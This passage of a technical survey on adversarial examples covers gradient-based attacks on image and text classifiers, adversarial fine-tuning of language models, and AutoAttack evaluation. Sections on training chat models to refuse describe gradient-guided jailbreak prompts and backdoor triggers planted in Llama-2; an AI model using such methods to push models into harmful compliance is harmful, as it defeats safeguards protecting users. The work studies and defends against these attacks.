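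Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a nonlinear version of this tilt, but they tested only linear models. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks are easier for people to interpret.

### What a defender of the linear explanation can reply

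The constant ratio depends on the weights lining up with the image. Suppose each of the d inputs is 1 or −1 and every weight has size a. If the signs of the weights match those of the inputs, the score is ad. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the score is typically about a√d in size. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the score by εad in both cases. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, that change is 3% of the score when the signs match, but 174% of the typical score when they are unrelated, which is enough to reverse its sign.

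Enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels that repeat information from their neighbours, so the weights still match the image. Higher resolution could weaken this match if it mostly added detail irrelevant to the class. The dimension argument therefore applies to classifiers whose weights match the image poorly, a case that Tanay and Griffin's experiment doesn't test.

This reply is consistent with boundary tilting, because a strongly tilted classifier puts much of its weight on directions in which the data hardly vary. Those weights add little to the score of a clean image, but an attacker can use them to change the score by perturbing the image along those directions. The reply doesn't defend the stronger claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient.

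### Gradients that grow with the image

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) extends the dimension argument from linear models to deep networks, starting with a single neuron. Programmers usually initialize a neuron's d weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, so that its output has about the same scale as its inputs. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, so the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows like √d, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the output by about ε√d.

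The same result holds for a deep ReLU network, whatever the widths of its layers. The derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. For a fully connected network with hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, the average squared derivative works out as follows:

1. The number of paths from one pixel to one output is n₁n₂⋯n_L.
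2. The standard initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. The product along one path has a variance of 2^(L+1)/(d·n₁⋯n_L).
3. Each of the L ReLUs on a path is active half the time, which multiplies the result by 1/2^L.
4. Different paths are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up to 2/d.

The widths cancel, and each entry of the gradient has size about √(2/d), so the ℓ1 norm of the gradient again grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks, including convolutional ones, under the simplifying assumption that ReLUs switch on and off independently of the weights. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the rule for the variances. If the budget for each norm allows the same typical change per pixel, the predicted damage grows like √d for every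 ℓp norm.

### Tests after training

The proof covers only untrained networks, because training changes the weights. To test trained ones, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with about the same number of parameters at each size. As image size increased, accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to fool.

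PGD training weakened this dependence and, at high enough strength, removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall. On a 12-class set of 256 × 256 pixel photographs, PGD training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on downsampled copies, so high resolution is not in itself a disadvantage.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 images contain no new information, so the data are unlikely to be the cause of the growth. A network could avoid it by averaging the 64 copies of each original pixel, which would give each copy 1/64 of the original weight and leave the ℓ1 norm of the gradient unchanged. Tanay and Griffin's SVM probably did something similar, since a penalty on squared weights favours spreading weight evenly over identical pixels. The two experiments disagree about resolution because they used different models and training methods. Initialisation seems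 to have an effect that ordinary training of a deep network doesn't remove.

Other researchers have proved that robustness becomes harder in high dimensions because of how the data are distributed, for example when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images are not spread out like this, since neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Their own theory, however, leaves out the data altogether, so it can't predict which trained networks will tilt their boundaries.

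They also found that, across CIFAR-10 networks trained with several defences, the average size of the loss gradient almost completely determined how many images an iterative attack could fool. The attack's budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the standard 8/255. At that size, first-order effects seem to account for most of the vulnerability.

### Why a random network is easy to fool

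A large gradient is harmful only if the score is small relative to it. A series of theorems covers both the gradient and the score for networks with random weights. The simplest case is a linear score wᵀx, where the input x has d coordinates and length √d, and the weights are random with variance 1/d. The score and ‖w‖₂ are both typically about 1, so a perturbation of length about 1 is enough to reverse the score's sign. For d = 3,072, that is about 1/55 of the input's length.

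Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost all such networks, following the gradient in very small steps reverses the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that the gradient stays above a minimum length along the path. The gradient may change direction, so the result doesn't require the network to be nearly linear.

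Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough for networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓᵀx),

where k is the number of hidden units, ψ is their activation function, each a_ℓ is randomly 1 or −1, and the entries of each w_ℓ are random with variance 1/d. The input again has length √d. The proof has four parts:

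1. **The output is of order 1.** Each w_ℓᵀx is about 1 in size. Adding k such terms with random signs gives a total of order √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels.
2. **The gradient's length is of order 1.** The gradient is (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓᵀx) w_ℓ, a sum of k vectors of length about 1 with random signs, so the same cancellation applies.
3. **The gradient changes little nearby.** For a smooth ψ, the largest second derivative in any direction is of order 1/√d. Over a distance r, the gradient changes by at most about r/√d, which is small as long as r is much less than √d.
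4. **The necessary distance is of order 1.** The linearised output reaches zero at a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length on the way, the output changes by at least 90% of the predicted amount. A slightly longer step therefore reverses the sign.

ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so Bubeck and colleagues count the hidden units that switch on or off. For 3,072 inputs and a step of length 2 in a direction unrelated to the weights, about 1% of the units switch, which changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. The full proof has to bound this change for every direction at once, including those that depend on the weights.

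The theorem therefore restricts the width k. For ReLU networks, k must exceed d by a factor of about log²d but stay far below an exponential function of d. Whether the result holds for widths close to d or exponentially large widths remains open. In simulations, a single gradient step reversed the sign of the output for every input once d and k were above 50. The same happened at larger sizes in networks with up to six hidden layers.

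*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider range of activation functions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend it to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. A single step along the gradient, with a relative length of order 1/√d, is still enough to change the output's sign, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. The result fails if depth increases fast enough with the input dimension d, because a random network's output is then nearly the same for every input and an attacker cannot change its sign.

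### What randomness leaves out

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. For random networks, they are right that the network is nearly linear over the relevant distance and that the perturbation exists for the same reason as in a random linear model. But a random network is untrained, so the sign of its output is no more accurate than chance, and reversing it does not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

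Training is meant to align the weights with the data, which can make the score much larger relative to the gradient. Tanay and Griffin's noise-and-colour SVM is an extreme case. The theorems also assume that the input is independent of the weights, which is false for any image in the training set. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as they need to, after starting nearly linear at random initialization, to be vulnerable for the same reason.

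A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham gives the theory some support. They scaled MNIST images to a Euclidean norm of 28 and trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 test examples, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, compared with the distance of order 1 predicted for random networks. But the search took many steps, so the result doesn't show that the trained networks were linear over that distance.

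### A theorem about trained networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a vulnerable network even when a robust one exists. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training moves it towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They proved that every such solution is easy to fool.

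Their simplest example has d training inputs. The i-th input is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half the inputs belong to each class. Both of these networks classify all of them correctly with a score of 1 or −1:

| | Robust network | Vulnerable network |
|---|---|---|
| Output of hidden unit j | max(0, 2x_j/√d − 1) | max(0, x_j/√d) |
| Distance at which an attack succeeds | over √d/2 | 2√2 |
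| The same for d = 3,072 | over 27.7 | 2.8 |

In the robust network, each input activates one unit and is far from activating the others. The vulnerable network has no thresholds, so every input lies exactly where all the other units switch on. Raising d/2 coordinates by 4/√d each turns on all the units of the opposite class, and their small contributions together reverse the score. Training favours the vulnerable network because its weights are smaller.

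The many small contributions recall Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, but the linear approximation at the clean input does not find this perturbation. Software normally sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, so the gradient contains only the one active unit, and the linear approximation places the boundary √d away, or 55 for d = 3,072. A small random shift of the input switches on about half of the other units, and one step of length 3 in the direction given by the gradient there reverses the prediction. Adversarial perturbations can thus exist because of a bend in the network, and the gradient taken after a random shift can be used to find them.

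In general, Vardi and colleagues find a single perturbation that, with a plus or minus sign, fools the network on every training example. With m training examples and reasonably balanced classes, its length is of order √(d/m). The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer network that such training could produce. This could explain transfer between networks trained on the same data, but not the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

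For random inputs, the theorem applies only to training sets of up to about √d examples, or 55 for d = 3,072. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, and a single short perturbation still reversed the prediction for at least 92% of them. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the experiments used random points with random labels, and the theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or test images.

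### How linear are real networks?

If near-linearity caused vulnerability, the most robust networks should be the least linear. Measurements show the opposite. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around an input. (The exception is single-step training, which can increase it.)

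*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) confirms the pattern on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The test compares the loss at a point between two random perturbations of an image with the value a straight line would give. The average squared error was about a hundred times smaller for robust networks than for an ordinary one, so the typical error was about ten times smaller. Random perturbations may miss curvature in the few directions that matter to an attacker.

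Roth and colleagues also tested seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks along random and adversarial directions from test images, comparing the activations of the last hidden layer with their linear prediction. The prediction remained good for the adversarially trained network throughout the budget used in training, which they had set at the smallest size that fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. The ordinary network departed much more from its linear prediction over the same distance.

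Part of this difference is a matter of scale, because Roth and colleagues report the absolute error and adversarial training also makes the activations change less. If all of a network's activations shrank tenfold, the error would also shrink tenfold, but the network would be no more linear. The error builds up as the perturbation crosses more of the boundaries where ReLUs switch, so the radius at which the approximation fails depends on the network, the direction and the error one is willing to accept.

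An attacker needs to know whether the gradient at the clean image still leads to a misclassification. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results suggest that first-order effects dominate for perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range. At the standard size of 8/255, the first gradient was enough to make Mądry and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify most images, but many others required recomputing the gradient during the attack.

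*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines a different kind of curvature, which is how sharply a network's representation of an image sequence bends. Adversarial training of a ResNet-50, a common image network, made the sequence straighter than in the original pixels, while training for resistance to small image shifts had only a slight effect. This is consistent with smoother processing in robust networks, but it doesn't measure how well a gradient predicts the loss.

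These results count against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A nearly linear network is easy to fool when its gradient is large compared with its margin, and adversarial training can reduce the gradient while making the network more linear. In ordinary networks, nonlinearity can help the attacker. Roth and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the Jacobian, which measures the network's greatest sensitivity to a small change, rose with distance from a clean image in an ordinary network but stayed low in an adversarially trained one. The gradient at the clean image can therefore underestimate the damage a perturbation will do to an ordinary network.

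## 2018 onward: first-order methods for text and language models

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a small amount, but can only swap, insert or delete whole tokens.

Gradients are still available because the model first turns each token into numbers. A token's one-hot code is a list with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the code by a learned matrix gives the token's embedding, the vector that the rest of the network works with. Backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to either the one-hot code or the embedding.

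*Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes some early attacks that perturbed word embeddings with FGSM or DeepFool and then replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest real word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) argues that doing this to every word in a sentence produces nonsense.

### The estimated effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, linearise the loss but consider only real tokens. Suppose the current token a has embedding e_a, a candidate b has embedding e_b, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing a with b changes the loss by approximately

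(e_b − e_a)ᵀg = ∂L/∂z_b − ∂L/∂z_a,

where z is the one-hot code. The two sides are equal because entry b of the one-hot gradient is e_bᵀg. After one forward and one backward pass, HotFlip can compare every possible swap at every position and take the one with the highest estimate. Testing them all directly in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 forward passes.

For example, suppose the current token A has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient there is (2, 1). The last column assumes that moving the embedding by (δ₁, δ₂) changes the true loss by 2δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁².

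| Candidate | Embedding | One-hot gradient | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1.5, 1.2) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| C | (3, 1) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| D | (0, 2) | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The estimate ranks C first, but switching to C actually leaves the loss unchanged. The linear approximation is usually less accurate over longer distances, and C is almost four times as far from A as B is. With an image, the attacker could take a shorter step towards C, but in this text example no token lies at that point. Many methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one and keep the best. Here, checking the top two is enough to find B.

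### Attacks on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. To combine several changes, they used a beam search that kept the ten most promising altered texts at each step and computed new gradients for each. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the network misclassify more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's answer from World to Sci/Tech. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones.

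They then compared ways of training the network to resist flips:

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Gradient-based noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The comparison favours training on flips, since the test attack also used flips. It still shows that resistance to small embedding changes may carry over only weakly to real edits. The best network also remained easy to fool, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the weaker attack used in training. That attack made all its flips at once from a single gradient, while the test attack recomputed the gradient as it went.

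Attacks on whole words were much less successful. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and added a few other restrictions. With one or two swaps, they could make a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

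### How good the estimates are

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient-based ranking of token swaps with the true ranking for a text-retrieval model. The top-ranked swap by gradient was the best one 9% of the time, and the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time. This is far better than chance with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but forward passes are still needed to check the candidates.

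*ADAPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in searches for text that activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The tokens ranked highest by gradient accounted for a disproportionate share of the real improvements, but improvements were spread almost evenly among the middle ranks, so the ranking missed many useful swaps. The gradient estimates were also biased towards certain common tokens and consistently too low for others.

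Gradient masking affects text models too. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier with deliberately misleading gradients. HotFlip changed the original model's prediction for 31.7% of texts by swapping one word. On the manipulated model, its first swap usually replaced the first word without changing the prediction, and it needed two swaps to succeed on a similar share of texts.

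Interpretability researchers use the same linear estimate to find out which parts of a model matter. They replace an internal activation with its value on a different input, and estimate the effect as the gradient times the difference. The accuracy varies widely:

- *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak relationship between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as they should have been.
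- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots, and 0.089 for another, π0.5.
- *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank single activations towards zero instead of replacing them. The median effect was within about 10% of the linear prediction, measured on eight chains of reasoning from one small language model.

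*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes large errors to cases where the quadratic term is larger than the linear one, and adds a second-order correction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few forward passes to correct the estimates, much as token attacks use them to check their shortlists.

### Small perturbations of embeddings in training

A training method doesn't have to produce readable text, so it can perturb the embeddings directly and keep the norm limit used for images. Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow had already done this for text classifiers. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) did the same when fine-tuning large pre-trained language models for particular tasks.

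FreeLB limits the Frobenius norm of the perturbation, the Euclidean length of the changes to all the embeddings in a text taken together. It starts from a random perturbation and takes PGD steps along the gradient. On eight language tasks, the best budgets were between 0.15 and 0.6, with two or three steps of 0.025 to 0.15. Ordinary PGD training uses only the final perturbation to update the weights, whereas FreeLB collects the weight gradients from backpropagation at each step, averages them and updates the weights once.

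These models also use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. If different units were switched off at each step of an attack, each gradient would come from a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the same units off throughout the attack, which raised the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, from 69.3 to 71.1.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalises changes in the model's output instead of using the correct label. It measures the change by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Like the ordinary KL divergence, this sum has a zero gradient at the clean input, so SMART starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. It then takes one step under an ℓ∞ budget, also of 0.00001. The step size is a hundred times the budget, so after projection most coordinates with a substantial gradient end up at the limit,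 much as in FGSM.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 356 million parameters. MNLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 tests whether it can identify the sentiment of film reviews. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
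|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| PGD | 90.5 | 87.4 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 |

Unlike most adversarial training on images, these methods improved performance on clean inputs. SMART's gains don't all come from the perturbations, because it also discourages weight updates that change the model's predictions too much. On RTE, a smaller model scored 63.5% with ordinary training, 70.8% with this second component alone, 71.2% with the perturbations alone, and 71.2% with both.

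The evidence for robustness is weaker. Zhu and colleagues used a 2,000-step PGD attack to measure how far the loss could rise near each example. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary training, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.0001 after FreeLB. The individual values varied greatly, and the test covered only changes to embeddings. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead language models. Accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1% overall but fell from 73.8% to 72.4% on the first of the dataset's three parts.

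FreeLB was still in use in 2026, but its extra passes through the network remain a drawback. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, reports that on a small model FreeLB only matched a KL-based method that needs less compute. The team dropped FreeLB for the larger model.

### Training chat models to refuse

Attackers can also use gradients to find prompts that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Searching for such prompts throughout training is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests instead. Each perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with about 2,570 for an earlier training method that searched for real text.

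Each token's embedding has its own ℓ2 budget, set relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. The budget was 0.05 or 0.075 for the three 7-billion-parameter models. For the two smaller models, the paper's main text and settings tables give different values, from 0.05 to 0.3. The attack changes the embeddings over ten steps to make a harmful answer more likely. Training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, does not, and it limits how far the model's preferences can drift from those of the original model.

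The table gives the success rates of two kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests, the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions:

| Model | Gradient-guided prompts | Prompts from another language model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
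| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |

Resistance to embedding changes carried over to real prompts here, though Mistral still failed against most prompts written by another model. MMLU understates the loss of ordinary ability. On a test of open-ended conversation, Gemma's score fell from 5.76 to 4.64 out of 10 with CAT. Phi-3-Mini refused harmless requests that imitated the phrasing of the harmful ones, which suggests that it had partly learned to reject a style of wording.

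The same fine-tuning without perturbations lowered the success rate of gradient-guided prompts on Gemma by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations were essential. Training with a single attack step lowered it by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but reduced ordinary ability slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under gradient-guided prompts. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of that size across only four models, so the correlation is weak support for using one attack to predict the other.

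### Perturbing hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, move the perturbation further into the network. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and h the part after it, the inner problem is

maximise L(h(f(x) + η), y) subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

Researchers perturb the more abstract representations in a model's hidden layers because they hope to trigger failures that are hard to find by searching through inputs. They don't expect a real attacker to reach these layers.

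Casper and colleagues tested this on a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, perturbing the third of its 24 layers with PGD. They measured the trade-off between performance on clean text and on text that people had written to fool such classifiers. Perturbing the hidden layer improved this trade-off by only 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. They also planted hidden triggers in the chat model Llama-2-7B that made it produce nonsense phrases, then tried to remove this behavior with further training that didn't include the triggers. Hidden-layer perturbations worked better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings of either method strengthened the model's response to the triggers.

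Later work varies both the perturbation and the goal. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses norm-limited changes to hidden layers to make models more consistent when a user rephrases a question. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains with random perturbations for only 20 steps, then averages the new weights with the original ones to preserve ordinary ability. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with changes to the text itself, which, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), improves on purely continuous training in about the same running time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why training on embedding perturbations can protect against altered prompts.

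### What an embedding budget means for the text

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits how much any pixel can change, but an embedding budget doesn't translate into a number of changed words. Almost no point within an embedding budget corresponds to a token, and if the budget is small, the original token may be the only one within reach.

Distance between embeddings also poorly predicts what a reader would notice. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing "local" to "loral" moved their network's representation of the word close to those of "moral" and "coral", although a reader can easily guess the intended word. Conversely, "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so a model may give them similar embeddings.

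The same perturbation budget can also have different effects in different models. If the layer after the embeddings is linear, multiplying all the embeddings by ten and dividing that layer's weights by ten leaves the model's output unchanged, but a fixed budget then has a tenth of the effect. Xhonneux and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling the budget to the embeddings. In hidden layers, Casper and colleagues tried scaling each unit's perturbation by how much its activation normally varies, but saw no clear difference. They describe the size of such perturbations as hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

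The allowed perturbation also depends on whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole text. In a text of 100 tokens, a total ℓ2 limit of 0.2 lets each embedding move by 0.02 if all move equally. A limit of 0.2 per token allows a total ℓ2 norm of up to 2.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) makes perturbations easier to interpret by letting embeddings move only towards those of existing words. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, also discard the smallest changes, so only a few words' embeddings move. A reader can then see which substitutions a perturbation points to, but the perturbed embedding usually still lies between those of actual words.

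Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text. This is true if the perturbations have no norm limit, or a limit large enough to cover the edits. Xhonneux and colleagues test models on prompts that add or replace whole tokens. These changes normally fall far outside the training budget, so the budget does not guarantee the resistance the models showed in the tests.

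## 2020 onward: standard test suites and checks on failed attacks

Until 2020, researchers usually chose the attacks used to test their own defences. Most ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size they picked themselves, and a step size that suited the defence badly made the reported accuracy too high. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* could overstate their results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, broke thirteen recent defences whose inventors had tried to adapt their attacks to the defence.

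Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, to need no tuning. It uses the same settings on every model and counts an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Two of the four attacks use APGD, the automatically tuned form of PGD. It starts with a step of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which mostly get closer together as the attack goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

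- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss found so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size didn't change there.

The attack halves its initial step size if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the small later ones refine the best result. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

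In the earlier two-input example, PGD with a step size of 1 alternated forever between two points with the same margin. Because no step improves the loss, the first condition would halve the step size to 0.5, which succeeded in three steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy for three losses. The PGD column shows results for the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

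| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss helped more than adjusting the step size. APGD with cross-entropy improved on PGD by less than one point, while switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss added more than five points.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is the negative margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

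DLR(x) = −(f_y − max_{c≠y} f_c) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎),

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are those two scores. It lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when another class takes the lead. Adding the same number to every score leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every score by the same positive number cancels in the ratio. The example below multiplies three scores by 1,000, with the first class correct:

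| Scores | Wrong-class weights in the cross-entropy gradient | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.24 and 0.09 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2,000, 1,000, 0 | 0 and 0 after rounding | 1,000 | −0.5 |

The two networks make the same predictions everywhere, but cross-entropy gives an attacker no gradient for the second one.

Rounding can distort the gradient well before it reaches zero, even in an undefended network. The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the gradient of the correct class's score by p_y − 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 when the correct score leads by 18, and this term disappears. The wrong classes' terms remain, so the gradient still pushes the wrong scores up but no longer pushes the correct one down.

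Croce and Hein show the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019). Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and APGD on that loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With the DLR loss, APGD lowered it to 41.16%.

The denominator of the DLR loss also steers the attack towards changing the prediction. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 1.9, with the correct class first, have the same margin as scores of 2, 1.9 and 0. Cross-entropy is higher for the first set (1.03 compared with 0.71) because it also increases with the third score. The DLR loss is higher for the second set (−0.05 compared with −1), so maximising it encourages the attack to concentrate on one rival class.

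AutoAttack uses a version aimed at one wrong class t at a time:

−(f_y − f_t) / (f₍₁₎ − ½(f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)).

With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 and have no gradient if t ranked third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

### Four different attacks

The complete suite consists of:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, with a single start.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
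3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the network's scores.

The first three attacks take 100 steps per run. FAB can succeed when large scores cause cross-entropy attacks to fail, and Square Attack works even if the network has no usable gradient. Targeting particular classes takes more runs but usually makes an attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than an untargeted one with five restarts for 35 of 36 networks, in one case by 12 points.

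Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a network trained with Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty, for which AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the result from a PGD test with 180 restarts.

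Five CIFAR-10 networks show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
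| Neural level sets | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

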